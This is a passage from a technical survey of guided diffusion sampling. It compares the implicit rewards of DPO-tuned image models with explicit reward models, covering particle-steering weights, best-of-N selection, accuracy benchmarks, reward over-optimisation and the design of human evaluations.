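The theorem doesn't cover the joint rule. It includes no reward gradient, and it assumes the tuned model is confined to a separate region, whereas a preference-tuned model usually reweights images that the reference can produce. The force argument still suggests that if both guidance directions remain bounded near the end of sampling, an inward pull that grows like $1/\sigma_t^2$ should eventually overpower them at any fixed $w$ and $\lambda$. This reasoning doesn't apply to the Gaussian example with no valid target, because a Gaussian has unbounded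 support.

*Towards a unified framework for guided diffusion models* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) instead proves that guidance improves expected reward over unguided sampling in the continuous-time limit. The guidance is the difference between a second score, trained on data reweighted by an explicit reward, and the original score. Each training update uses one noise level and doesn't simulate a whole sampling run. Using this score difference for the explicit term of the joint rule would avoid the backward pass but require a training run for each reward. The guarantee concerns the average reward, so a sampler can satisfy it and still miss the joint target.

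The assumption least likely to hold in practice is that the scores are exact. Cao and colleagues attribute implausible guided images to inaccurate scores or coarse steps, and their proof suggests that stronger guidance may require finer steps. Their result still holds if the score error is small everywhere, but training controls only the average error over noisy versions of the training data. Guided samples follow a different distribution, and Cao and colleagues call this mismatch the main obstacle to extending the theorem. In the joint rule, the score difference and the reward gradient can both move a sample to states where the networks had little training, and the next step then relies on their predictions there.

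## Proposing with the tuned model and selecting with the reward model

The additive rule needs a reward gradient at every step, which is slow to compute and often wrong early in sampling. An engineer can avoid this gradient by generating several candidates with the tuned model, or an extrapolation of it, and using the reward model only to score them. The sampler can select among the candidates once, when the images are finished, or repeatedly during sampling, as in particle steering.

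Proposing with a tuned model can help because selection can only choose among the images that were generated. In the earlier example, 1 image in 100 was good and 64 draws contained a good one 47 per cent of the time. If tuning makes a good image 7.4 times as likely relative to a bad one, about 7 per cent of images are good, and nine draws give about the same chance. *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) describes the equivalent problem for particle steering of text, where poor proposals rarely reach high-reward regions, so most particles soon have very low weights. The tuned model is the worse proposer if tuning has made the images that the reward model favours rarer.

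### Weights for two targets

A particle's weight is the probability of its whole denoising path under the target, divided by the probability of that path under the sampler that produced it. Let $Q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)$ be the step distribution of the proposer. The simplest target is the proposer's own output tilted by the reward. The path probabilities then cancel:

$$W = \frac{e^{\lambda r(c,x_0)} \prod_t Q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{\prod_t Q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} = e^{\lambda r(c,x_0)} .$$

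Only the reward is left to apply, and particle steering divides it among several checks during sampling. With the tuned model as proposer, the target is $p_{\mathrm{tuned}} \exp(\lambda r)$, which is the joint target at $w = 1$. With an extrapolated proposer, the target is the distribution produced by the summed scores, tilted by the reward. This target includes the composition error, so selecting by reward doesn't remove it.

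To reach the joint target at some other $w$, the weight must also contain the ratio of the clean densities, which is too expensive to compute directly. The paths provide a way round this. If both models exactly reverse the same noising process, the probability of a path under either model is the density of its final image times the probability of noising that image along the path. The second factor is the same for both models, so

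$$\prod_t \frac{M_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)}{M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} = \frac{p_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x_0 \mid c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0 \mid c)},$$

where $M_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and $M_{\mathrm{tuned}}$ are the two models' step distributions. The implicit reward of a finished image is thus the sum of step log-ratios along the path that led to it. Substituting this into the joint target gives

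$$W = e^{\lambda r(c,x_0)} \prod_t \frac{M_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)^{1-w}\, M_{\mathrm{tuned}}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)^{w}}{Q(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)} .$$

If the tuned model proposes, each step contributes $(M_{\mathrm{ref}}/M_{\mathrm{tuned}})^{1-w}$, which equals 1 at $w = 1$. If the extrapolated sampler proposes with the same $w$, completing the square in the Gaussian exponents leaves

$$\exp\!\left( \frac{w(w-1)}{2\eta_t^2} \left\| \mu_{\mathrm{tuned}} - \mu_{\mathrm{ref}} \right\|^2 \right),$$

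where $\mu_{\mathrm{tuned}}$ and $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the means of the two models' steps and $\eta_t^2$ is their common variance. With very fine steps, this is the corrector that Skreta and colleagues derived. It depends only on the current state, so the sampler can compute it before drawing the next one. Both corrections require fresh noise at each step. Without it, a step has only one possible outcome and the ratio is undefined.

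*A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models* (Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues, 2025) gives the general weight for a target built on one base model. The weight includes a correction, which is the base model's step probability divided by the proposer's. If the reference is the base and the tuned model is the proposer, this is the case $w = 0$. The correction then cancels the tuned model's preference, so the particles approach the reference tilted by the explicit reward alone, and the tuned model affects only how quickly they do so.

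A two-image example shows how much the choice of target matters. The reference is equally likely to produce A or B, while the tuned model is 7.4 times as likely to produce A as B. The explicit reward is higher for B, making $e^{\lambda r}$ 2.7 times as large for B as for A. The tuned model generates the proposals in every row of the table. The last column is $(\sum W)^2 / (K \sum W^2)$ for a large number $K$ of particles, a standard measure of the fraction that effectively contribute after weighting.

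| $w$ in the target | Weight of B relative to A | Share of A in the result | Effective share of particles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.1 | 27% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 50% | 42% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 82% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 95% | 95% |

The same candidates and reward produce A anywhere from 27 to 95 per cent of the time. Correcting back to the reference also leaves only 22 per cent of the particles effective, compared with 82 per cent when proposing from the reference. Real images can differ in log-ratio by far more than these two, which lowers the effective share further. For most purposes, $w = 1$ looks like the sensible default, since it needs one generator and no correction.

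### Particle steering on DPO models

Papers on steering usually treat preference tuning as a competing method. Wang and colleagues, for example, compare their method with a Diffusion-DPO model but draw all their proposals from the untuned model. Singhal and colleagues make the same comparison but also steer the tuned models, which combines the two methods at $w = 1$.

The experiments used the public DPO versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, with ImageReward as the explicit reward and $\lambda = 10$. Four particles went through 100 denoising steps with five checks, and the sampler returned the particle with the highest reward. The weights used each particle's highest score so far instead of its latest change in score. ImageReward scores run from about −2 to 2, so a particle that reaches the top early can't improve further, and weighting by change would penalize it. A final weight brings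 the total weight to $e^{\lambda r}$. In tests on untuned models, weighting by the highest score improved prompt following but could leave the particles less varied.

| Model | Sampling | GenEval | ImageReward | HPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5 | single sample | 0.448 | 0.19 | 0.245 |
| SD 1.5, DPO | single sample | 0.467 | 0.34 | 0.255 |
| SD 1.5 | steered | 0.546 | 0.90 | 0.263 |
| SD 1.5, DPO | steered | 0.575 | 0.89 | 0.276 |
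| SDXL | single sample | 0.557 | 0.87 | 0.289 |
| SDXL, DPO | single sample | 0.581 | 0.86 | 0.296 |
| SDXL | steered | 0.649 | 1.30 | 0.302 |
| SDXL, DPO | steered | 0.676 | 1.20 | 0.317 |

Steering improved both tuned models on all three measures. With steering, the tuned models did better than the untuned ones on GenEval and HPS, which weren't used for selection, but worse on ImageReward, which was. This may be because the tuned models limited over-optimisation of ImageReward. It could also be because their candidates varied less, so fewer of them scored exceptionally high. Singhal and colleagues don't test either explanation.

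The GenEval advantage is less certain because the paper's table lists 0.575 and 0.676 for the two steered DPO models, while its discussion gives 0.56 and 0.65. With the lower figures, the tuned SDXL only ties with the untuned one, and the gain on SD 1.5 shrinks to about 0.01. The comparison also omits best-of-4 on the tuned models. On the untuned SDXL, best-of-4 already reached 0.635, so most of the benefit there came from having four candidates and little from selecting among them during sampling.

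### A colour direction with PickScore

Lu and colleagues ran the experiment that comes closest to using a score difference and an explicit reward in the same sampler. Their pair consisted of the two SDXL colour models described earlier, one tuned towards red and the other away from it, with plain SDXL as the anchor. At each step, the guided score proposed new states for all the particles, and PickScore rated the clean estimates and determined which particles survived. They averaged the results over Pick-a-Pic test prompts:

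| Method | PickScore | RedScore |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.11 | 5.91 |
| PickScore steering alone | 22.21 | 5.61 |
| Colour pair alone | 21.85 | 6.80 |
| Both | 22.26 | 7.02 |

The colour pair made images redder and lowered PickScore. Adding selection by PickScore recovered the lost PickScore and raised redness from 6.80 to 7.02. If the two effects had simply added, the combination would have scored 21.95 on PickScore and 6.50 on redness, so it did better than that on both. The rise in redness is odd, because selecting by PickScore made the base model's images less red, and Lu and colleagues don't explain it.

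This table has no error bars, but a repeat of a different experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. Rerunning the five-pair comparison on another machine with the same prompts changed the base model's PickScore from 22.11 to 22.03 and its RedScore from 5.91 to 5.82. Judging by those changes, the recovery of PickScore from 21.85 to 22.26 is probably real, as is the extra redness compared with steering alone. The difference between 22.21 and 22.26 is too small to count as an improvement.

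The evaluation also lacks a simpler baseline, in which PickScore is used to select among images from a model fine-tuned for redness. On the same benchmark, that model alone scored 21.95 on PickScore and 7.32 on RedScore, better on both than guidance with the colour pair. Adding selection by PickScore might have matched the combination.

The experiment shows that the two mechanisms can run together, but it gives little evidence about combining human preferences. The colour models came from supervised training on recoloured Pick-a-Pic images, so their log-ratio measures redness rather than human preference. PickScore, the only explicit reward, was both the selector and the only measure of general quality. RedScore is better evidence for the colour effect because it is a formula applied to the finished pixels and was not used in sampling. Nobody tested the more relevant pair, a DPO model and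 its reference, in this sampler.

The weights don't target the joint distribution either. Lu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't correct for the proposer, so at best it tilts the guided sampler's output. As printed, it also weights particles by $\exp(\lambda r)$ at every step, rather than by the change in reward. Resampling repeatedly with those weights counts the reward once per step, so over 50 steps the total tilt would be far stronger than a single factor of $\exp(\lambda r)$. They say their steering runs follow the public implementation of Singhal and colleagues' method, so the code may differ from the printed algorithm.

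### A verifier after DPO

The largest reported gains come from plain best-of-N on a different kind of generator. *Can We Generate Images with CoT?* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses Show-o, which represents an image as discrete tokens and fills them in over 18 steps. Because Show-o assigns probabilities to tokens, DPO applies to it almost as it does to a language model.

Their explicit reward came from LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether an image accurately represented its prompt and used the probability of "yes" as the score. To improve this verifier, they generated about 50 images for each of 13,000 prompts, labelled them as matching or not, and fine-tuned it on 288,000 examples. For DPO, they paired a matching image with a non-matching one for the same prompt, which gave 10,000 pairs. They then ran a second round of DPO on new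 images from the tuned model. The verifier chose the best of 20 images. GenEval scores were:

| Method | Counting | Position | Attribute binding | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Show-o | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Verifier alone | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Two rounds of DPO alone | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.65 |
| Both | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

The two methods gained 0.10 and 0.12 separately and 0.19 together, close to the sum of 0.22, so their gains overlap surprisingly little for methods trained on the same labels. A likely reason is that DPO makes correct images more common, while the verifier picks out a correct image when the generator produces one only some of the time. The clearest example is position. Show-o placed objects correctly in only 11 per cent of cases, so the verifier often had few good candidates, and it helped more after DPO had raised that share to 40 per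 cent. For counting, the combination scored slightly below the verifier alone.

Selecting images with the verifier mattered more than fine-tuning it on those labels. Even without fine-tuning, the verifier raised the DPO model's score from 0.65 to 0.70. GenEval scores images with a separate object detector, so the gain isn't just a higher score on the reward that guided selection. However, Guo and colleagues wrote their training prompts with GenEval's six templates, excluding only the prompts in the test set. Both methods were therefore trained on prompts like those in the test, and the result may not carry over to general image quality.

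They also tried selecting during generation. A verifier fine-tuned on intermediate images raised the untuned Show-o's score only from 0.53 to 0.55, compared with 0.63 for one that judged finished images. Early images were too unclear to judge, and late ones were too similar to tell apart. A third verifier first decided whether an image was clear enough to assess, then dropped unpromising candidates and ranked the rest when they were finished. With this verifier, Show-o scored 0.67 untuned and 0.74 after DPO. Particle steering involves a similar choice about when to check candidates, though a diffusion model's clean estimates differ from Show-o's half-filled images.

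### Critics and robot policies

In robot control, a critic or a learned model of the environment can replace the image reward model. The policy proposes short sequences of actions, and the critic estimates how each would turn out.

Du and Song (2025), in *DynaGuide*, compared selection with gradient guidance on a diffusion policy that they didn't tune. They trained a dynamics model to predict the robot's future camera view from its current view and a proposed action sequence. The reward was the predicted view's similarity to images of desired outcomes, minus its similarity to images of undesired ones. One sampler ranked several action sequences by this reward, and the other used the reward's gradient while denoising a single sequence. They report that ranking worked poorly for behaviours that the policy rarely produced, whereas the gradient could make them more common. Tuning the policy towards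 the desired behaviour should help ranking, because the policy would propose that behaviour more often, but their experiments don't test this.

Lin, Shakkottai and colleagues (2026), in *ReGuide*, did put an external model on top of a tuned robot policy, but used the result as training data. Their loop has four steps:

1. Run a policy trained on a few demonstrations, and guide it with gradients from a dynamics model when it starts to drift.
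2. Keep only the runs that complete the task.
3. Fine-tune the policy on these runs together with the earlier data.
4. Guide the tuned policy with the same dynamics model to collect another batch, and tune again.

Lin and colleagues generate whole runs with the guided policy, select those that pass a success test, and tune the next policy on them. The selection improves the next policy rather than the current action, and the tuning does not use preference pairs. On a simulated task called Transport, the original policy succeeded in 47 per cent of 2,500 runs, or 51 per cent with guidance. One round of tuning raised success to 65 per cent, and a second to 69 per cent. On Tool Hang, a much harder task, the corresponding figures were 3, 4, 16 and 24 per cent. Lin and colleagues do not report a success rate for a tuned policy with guidance.

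The second round needed more guided runs to reach its best result. Lin and colleagues suggest this is partly because they trained the dynamics model on the original policy's behaviour and never updated it, so it matched the tuned policy less well. An image reward model could have the same problem if tuning moves the generator towards images unlike those people compared.

### Compute compared with the additive rule

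Selection replaces backward passes with additional forward ones. For 50 denoising steps with classifier-free guidance, the counts for one returned image are:

| Method | Generator forward passes | Reward calls | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive rule, $w = 1$ | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Additive rule, other $w$ | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Best of 4 from the tuned model | 400 | 4 | 0 |
| 4 particles, tuned proposer, 5 checks | 400 | 20 | 0 |
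| 4 particles, extrapolated proposer, 5 checks | 800 | 20 | 0 |

The backward passes make the additive rule slow. Singhal and colleagues timed both approaches on untuned SD 1.5. A single sample took 2.4 seconds, four steered particles took 8.1 seconds, and gradient guidance took 20 seconds. Steering also scored higher than gradient guidance on GenEval (0.54 against 0.45) and ImageReward (0.90 against 0.67). Using the gradient to propose and the reward to select took 55 seconds and raised ImageReward to 1.29, but GenEval only to 0.56.

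Frequent checks can remove this advantage. On SDXL, Lu and colleagues measured 3.2 seconds for a plain image and 43.6 seconds for PickScore steering with four particles. Four plain images would take about 13 seconds, so decoding, scoring and resampling probably take most of the other 31. They don't report a time for the combined colour experiment. Its proposer runs three networks, so generating four particles would take about 38 seconds, and with the same overhead the total would be roughly 70 seconds per image.

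Selection can take longer than using reward gradients when it needs many more candidates. In *Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models*, Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad used PickScore to steer the untuned Stable Diffusion 2.1. Selection among 30 candidates took 43 times as long as plain sampling, while 4 candidates with occasional reward gradients took 12 times as long. Both raised PickScore by about 9 per cent, and the version with gradients stayed closer to the original model's images. Pure selection needed many candidates because the untuned model had to produce good ones by chance. A tuned model could reduce that number without reward gradients, but Goyal and colleagues didn't include one.

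## Which signal is more reliable

Both ways of combining the signals assume that each signal tracks human preference to some degree. Researchers test this on pairs of images that people have already compared, counting how often the reward is higher for the preferred image. Guessing would score 50 per cent. On this test, current explicit reward models clearly outperform the implicit rewards of published tuned models. But the test uses ordinary images, and a reward that ranks those well can still fail on the unusual images that guidance produces.

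### Implicit reward accuracy

Computing the density of a finished image is too slow for thousands of pairs, so the test uses denoising errors instead. The evaluator adds noise $\epsilon$ to each image, runs both models on the result, and computes

$$r_t(x_0) = \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2 - \left\| \epsilon - \epsilon_{\theta}(x_t, t, c) \right\|^2 .$$

This is the excess error $\Delta(x_t)$ with its sign reversed, so it is positive when the tuned model denoises the image better than the reference does. The implicit reward ranks a pair correctly if $r_t$ is higher for the preferred image. Multiplying by the KL coefficient $\beta$ wouldn't change the ranking.

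In *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran this test on 5,000 random pairs from the Pick-a-Pic v2 validation set. They also measured how often each tuned model's image outscored Stable Diffusion 1.5's for the same prompt and seed. All figures are percentages, and the last column averages results across five automatic scorers, including PickScore.

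| Tuning | Implicit reward accuracy | Win rate on PickScore | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-DPO, released model | 48.26 | 77.76 | 67.10 |
| KTO, released model | 50.68 | 80.84 | 76.46 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred images | 50.72 | 79.96 | 76.75 |
| DSPO | 51.30 | 81.44 | 76.92 |
| Diffusion-DPO with Kang and colleagues' changes | 60.12 | 89.96 | 78.83 |

Random guessing on 5,000 pairs would score between 48.6 and 51.4 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. Three of the models score within that range, and the released DPO model scores just below it. The DPO loss is built from this same comparison, so the released model's training objective has not generalised to new pairs.

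Kang and colleagues modified DPO by periodically replacing the reference with the current model, until the reference had drifted a set distance from the original, and by giving more weight to the noisier steps. Because the reference changes during training, anyone who uses the trained model for guidance needs to know which reference the 60.12 per cent applies to.

A single noise draw also gives only a rough measurement. The full log-ratio combines errors from every noise level, and random variation in one draw pulls the measured accuracy towards 50 per cent. Averaging over many draws would be a fairer test. But measurement noise can't be the whole explanation, because the modified DPO model reached 60 per cent.

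The conference version, *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (Kang, Lim and colleagues, 2026), reports accuracy by noise level for a model trained with the moving reference. Accuracy was markedly lower at the noisiest steps, where the sampler sets the image's layout. Heavy noise hides much of the difference between two images, so some loss of accuracy at those steps is unavoidable.

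### What near-chance accuracy means for guidance

Sampling from the tuned model is the same as guiding the reference model with the score difference at $w = 1$. The released DPO model's images beat SD 1.5's on PickScore 78 per cent of the time, so its score difference must steer sampling towards images with higher PickScores. However, the same model's log-ratio can't be used to tell which image in a pair is preferred.

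The row for plain fine-tuning suggests how both can be true. That model trained only on preferred images, so its log-ratio measures how closely an image resembles them. The rejected image in a pair may resemble them almost as closely, which would keep accuracy near chance. But Jiang and colleagues observe that the images in these preference datasets are generally better than SD 1.5's own, so moving towards them improves the output even if the log-ratio contains little information about which of two good images people would choose. This explanation fits DPO less well, because DPO also trains on the rejected images.

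Ranking and steering also depend on different properties of the log-ratio. Suppose that images come in two styles, and that the log-ratio equals true quality plus a bonus of 10 for the first style. If style is unrelated to quality, the bonus outweighs quality in every mixed pair (one image from each style), and accuracy on those pairs is 50 per cent. But within either style the bonus is constant, so the gradient of the log-ratio equals the gradient of quality. Conversely, a log-ratio that consists only of a constant bonus for the better style ranks mixed pairs perfectly but has no gradient within that style.

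The bonus does harm earlier in sampling, when the noisy state could still become either style. At that stage, the score difference pulls samples strongly towards the first style, and the tuned model's ratio of first-style to second-style samples ends up about $e^{10}$, or 22,000, times the reference model's. Low accuracy may therefore appear as a drift in style, even while fine details improve.

Because its accuracy is near chance, the log-ratio can't be used to judge finished images, and there is little reason to read $\beta/w$ as an effective KL coefficient. Values of $w$ above 1 may still raise quality, but an engineer can only find out by sampling at several weights and looking at the images.

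### The eight-Gaussian experiment

In the eight-cluster experiment by Jiang and colleagues, DPO overfitted and collapsed even though every label was correct. They tuned a small network that had already learned to generate all eight clusters, in separate runs with $\beta$ set to 0.5, 1 and 3.

The tuned model should favour the good clusters and keep their original proportions, since no pair gives a reason to favour one good cluster over another. But as training went on, the samples became unevenly spread over the clusters, and the degree of collapse depended on $\beta$.

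Perfectly consistent labels are part of the problem because, under Bradley–Terry, a preference probability of 1 requires an infinite reward gap. The loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so training has no natural stopping point. Real datasets can have the same effect if each pair has only one label and the network memorises it.

Jiang and colleagues offer another explanation. They report that at large $\beta$ the probabilities of good and bad points both fell, which the DPO loss permits. However, they plot negative log-likelihoods, and a fall in those would mean the probabilities rose, so the direction of the change is unclear. Kang and colleagues have firmer evidence from images. When they moved the reference without a limit, the gap between the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected images grew, but so did the model's denoising error, and image quality deteriorated.

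Jiang and colleagues show the eight-Gaussian results as plots without numerical measures, and they didn't train a separate reward model on the same pairs. The experiment is evidence against trusting a DPO log-ratio after long training, but it doesn't show that an explicit reward would have done better. Fine-tuning on the good points alone was stable and covered all four good clusters.

Kang and colleagues argue that Diffusion-DPO has nearly the opposite fault, because the model stays too close to the original and changes its images only subtly. Their attempt to fix this with a higher learning rate suggests that both diagnoses can be right. Multiplying the rate by five made the model collapse, and its average win rate dropped from 69 to 24 per cent. Lowering $\beta$ from 5,000 to 1,000 made almost no difference. DPO on images seems to leave little room between learning too little and breaking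 the model.

### Explicit reward accuracy

In *DRM*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared explicit reward models on four sets of human comparisons. DRM is their own model, and HPSv3 is a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model. CLIP was trained only to match images with captions, not to predict preferences. The figures show the percentage of pairs each model ranked correctly.

| Reward model | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward | HPDv2 | HPDv3 |
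|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60.8 | 57.1 | 65.1 | 48.6 |
| ImageReward | 61.1 | 65.1 | 74.0 | 58.6 |
| PickScore | 70.5 | 61.6 | 79.8 | 65.6 |
| HPSv2 | 63.8 | 65.7 | 83.3 | 65.3 |
| HPSv3 | 72.8 | 66.8 | 85.4 | 76.9 |
| DRM | 73.4 | 64.1 | 82.2 | 74.0 |

On Pick-a-Pic, the best explicit rewards are about 13 points more accurate than the best implicit reward in Kang and colleagues' test. That implicit reward is only about as accurate as plain CLIP. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different samples of pairs, and the explicit models scored clean images while the implicit reward scored noisy ones.

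The best scores may be close to the limit for this dataset. Jiang and colleagues cite agreement of roughly 70 per cent when people relabel Pick-a-Pic pairs. If two independent people agree that often, even a perfect predictor of the majority view would match only 70 to 82 per cent of the labels, depending on how much the pairs vary in difficulty.

Reward models are less accurate on preference data from datasets they weren't trained on. PickScore gets 70.5 per cent on its own dataset, Pick-a-Pic, but 61.6 per cent on ImageReward's pairs, and HPSv2 falls from 83.3 per cent on its own dataset to 63.8 per cent on Pick-a-Pic. DRM was trained on pairs from HPDv3, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward, following HPSv3's recipe, so three of its four tests resemble its training data.

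DRM is one of several reward models built from image generators. Zhang and colleagues took Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, removed its last three layers, and added a small network that outputs one number. They trained it on 1.4 million samples with random amounts of noise added, so a sampler can use it to score an intermediate state directly instead of scoring a blurry estimate of the clean image. On one test set, its accuracy was 74 per cent on clean images, 73 per cent halfway through the noise schedule, and 65 per cent three quarters of the way through.

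The same network with random starting weights reached only 57.5 per cent on Pick-a-Pic after one pass through the data, while the pretrained version reached 72.1 per cent at the same resolution. A generator's internal features evidently contain much information about preferences, which a separate output can be trained to extract. The weak implicit rewards therefore don't show that diffusion networks can't represent preferences.

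But some of the gap comes from the choice of network. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents DiNa-LRM, which also uses SD 3.5 Medium and averages 71.5 per cent over four test sets. Older explicit rewards built on SD 1.5 and SDXL, the generators Kang and colleagues used, average just under 62 per cent on the same sets.

Training choices matter as much. When DiNa-LRM was trained only on clean images, it scored 74.4 per cent on HPDv3, its training dataset, but 59.2 per cent on HPDv2. Training at all noise levels, and treating comparisons between noisier images as less certain, raised the HPDv2 score to 82.1 per cent and left the HPDv3 score almost unchanged at 75.0. Testing on HPDv3 alone would have missed most of the improvement.

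### Accuracy under pressure

Suppose that an image's reward and its true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$. The reward then ranks a random pair correctly with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} .$$

An accuracy of 60 per cent corresponds to a correlation of 0.31, and 73.4 per cent to 0.67. Best-of-N selection would therefore achieve 31 and 67 per cent, respectively, of the quality gain possible with a perfect judge. Label noise makes both correlations look lower than they are. Under this statistical model, the explicit reward is about twice as useful for selection as the preference-tuned model's signal, and selecting from more samples always helps.

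Strong optimisation breaks the assumption because it produces images for which the old correlation no longer holds. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) tuned a video generator, Wan 2.1 with 1.3 billion parameters, against a frozen reward model that took the generator's internal features as input. Over 1,000 updates, the average reward rose from 0.636 to 0.742. Dynamic degree, which measures how much the videos move, fell from 68.1 to 27.8, and imaging quality fell from 67.9 to 64.2. Subject consistency rose slightly, as expected when videos move less. By update 500, the reward model scored generated videos higher than real ones (0.753 compared with 0.554).

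That run included a training term that kept the generator close to real data. Without it, the videos began to blur around update 15 and had collapsed by update 100. Su and colleagues attribute the failure to the generator moving outside the data the reward model had learned from. Errors in tuning accumulate over hundreds of updates, whereas a guided sampler starts afresh for every image, so its drift has less time to build up. It can still reach states unfamiliar to the reward model in the same way.

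Diffusion-based rewards for images show a milder version of this problem. Liu and colleagues tuned SD 3.5 Medium against DiNa-LRM for 150 steps and held out PickScore as an independent check. Both scores rose, but longer runs produced invented objects and drifting style. They also warn that a model working on compressed images may miss flaws that appear only in the pixels.

These failures also make implicit rewards less reliable whenever the tuned model learned from a reward model. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that generators raised their training reward through shortcuts that damaged other aspects of the image. For example, a model tuned only on GenEval simplified its compositions and left out backgrounds. A KL penalty mostly slowed this down, since runs with and without the penalty showed similar damage at equal reward. The log-ratio of such a model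 contains the shortcut, so the score difference will steer towards it even if the sampler doesn't use the reward model.

### Evidence from language models

For language models, *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model Induced by Direct Preference Optimization* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares DPO's implicit reward with a separately trained explicit one, a comparison that is missing for images. The two rewards fitted the training data about equally well, but the implicit reward did worse on new data, especially when it differed in kind from the training data. Over five such tests, the implicit reward's accuracy was 3 per cent lower on average and 7 per cent lower at worst. Jiang and colleagues cite this work when they call DPO prone to overfitting.

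A language model can compute the log-ratio of a text exactly, so this gap isn't caused by noise draws or by the bound in the Diffusion-DPO loss. Those approximations could make the gap larger for images. But the result comes from a different kind of model trained on different data, and the gap of a few points is much smaller than the one between Kang and colleagues' implicit rewards and PickScore. The result supports the ordering of the two signals but doesn't estimate the size of the gap for diffusion models.

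Explicit rewards can also be over-optimised in language models. Su and colleagues cite 2023 work by Gao and colleagues that showed how over-optimisation grows as a language model is optimised more strongly against its reward model.

### Agreement between related signals

Agreement between the two rewards is weaker confirmation when they share mistakes. For example, if an explicit reward is right on 73.4 per cent of pairs, an implicit one is right on 60.1 per cent, and their errors are independent, they are right 81 per cent of the time when they agree. If the implicit reward is instead wrong on every pair that the explicit one gets wrong, that figure falls to 69 per cent, which is lower than the explicit reward's own accuracy.

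Two rewards trained on Pick-a-Pic will probably fall between these cases. Their training data has the same prompts, image generators and annotators, including the mistaken labels. If those annotators tended to pick saturated colours over accurate ones, both rewards can learn that preference and agree on the less accurate image.

How much agreement between the two rewards is worth depends on their accuracy as well as their independence. With the released DPO model's accuracy of 48.3 per cent, the rewards would be right only 72 per cent of the time when they agreed, even if their errors were independent. An engineer should therefore measure both rewards on the same fresh pairs and count how often both are wrong before treating agreement as evidence.

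### Scoring with the guiding reward

Selecting the image that a scorer rates highest raises that scorer's reported score even when it doesn't improve quality. If four images are of identical quality and their ratings differ only through random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest-rated image will score about 1.03 above average. If half of the variation in a scorer's ratings is error and the rest is quality, about half of the reported gain is error. Gradient guidance can inflate the score further because it steers images toward errors that raise the score, while selection only picks from errors that occur by chance.

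A gain is more credible when it is measured by a scorer that did not guide the sampling, because the sampler directly raises the rating it selects for. Zhang and colleagues used DRM to guide sampling from SD 3.5 Medium, with no preference-tuned model involved. At each step, the sampler generated six candidate next states and kept the one that DRM rated highest. ImageReward rose from 1.01 to 1.15 and HPSv3 from 8.95 to 9.49, while the time per image rose from 2.9 to 9.8 seconds. Neither of these scorers guided the sampling, but DRM was trained on data from the same sources as both. If all three learned the same bias, images that matched it would score higher even if they were no better.

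Preference-tuned models raise the same difficulty even without a reward model in the sampler. Kang and colleagues' model, trained on Pick-a-Pic, beat SD 1.5 on PickScore in 90 per cent of cases but on CLIP in only 65 per cent. This gap doesn't prove that the PickScore result is inflated, because CLIP measures only how well an image matches its prompt. The released KTO model was also trained on Pick-a-Pic, yet it did better on HPSv2 than on PickScore. Automatic scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, and neither Kang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues used human judges.

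### What a human evaluation should contain

A useful study would use prompts that appear in none of the training datasets and annotators who labelled none of those datasets. It would compare the reference model, the tuned model, each signal alone, and the combination. It should also include best-of-N sampling from the tuned model with the same computing time as the combination, since that is the simpler alternative. The researchers should choose $w$ and $\lambda$ using separate prompts before anyone sees the test images.

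Annotators would see pairs in random order, without knowing which method made which image, and could declare a tie. Separate questions about prompt match, visible flaws and overall preference would show whether a method had improved one while worsening another. Annotators would also need to see several images from the same method for one prompt, because pairs can't show whether a method keeps making the same picture. Repeating some pairs with new people would measure how reliable the labels are.

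The study needs about 800 independent comparisons to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true win rate of 55 per cent at the usual 5 per cent significance level. Votes on the same prompt aren't independent, so adding prompts is better than collecting more votes on each.

Researchers could also use the new votes to test the two rewards directly. For every pair, they could compute both rewards, averaging the implicit one over many noise levels and draws, and report how often each matched the human choice. They should report results for ordinary and strongly guided images separately, because existing accuracy figures mainly cover ordinary images, while a sampler depends on accuracy for strongly guided ones.

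## How the mixing weights are chosen

A sampler that uses both signals needs an implicit weight $w$ and an explicit weight $\lambda$. Together they determine how far samples move from the reference model and how much of that movement comes from each signal. Suppose that both rewards use the same units and that tuning reached its optimum. The total strength $A$ and the explicit reward's share $m$ are then

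$$A = \frac{w}{\beta} + \lambda, \qquad m = \frac{\lambda}{A} .$$

In the earlier example with a total strength of 4, $\lambda = 2$ and the explicit reward's share is one half. Doubling $\lambda$ raises the strength to 6 and the share to two thirds. If the images improve, the engineer can't tell whether the larger share or the greater strength helped. Setting $w = \beta A(1-m)$ and $\lambda = Am$ lets the engineer change the strength $A$ and the share $m$ separately.

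*MARBLE* (2026), a method for training a generator on several rewards, combines the reward gradients to decide which qualities to improve and separately adds the KL penalty to limit how far the generator moves.

### Why raw weights are not comparable
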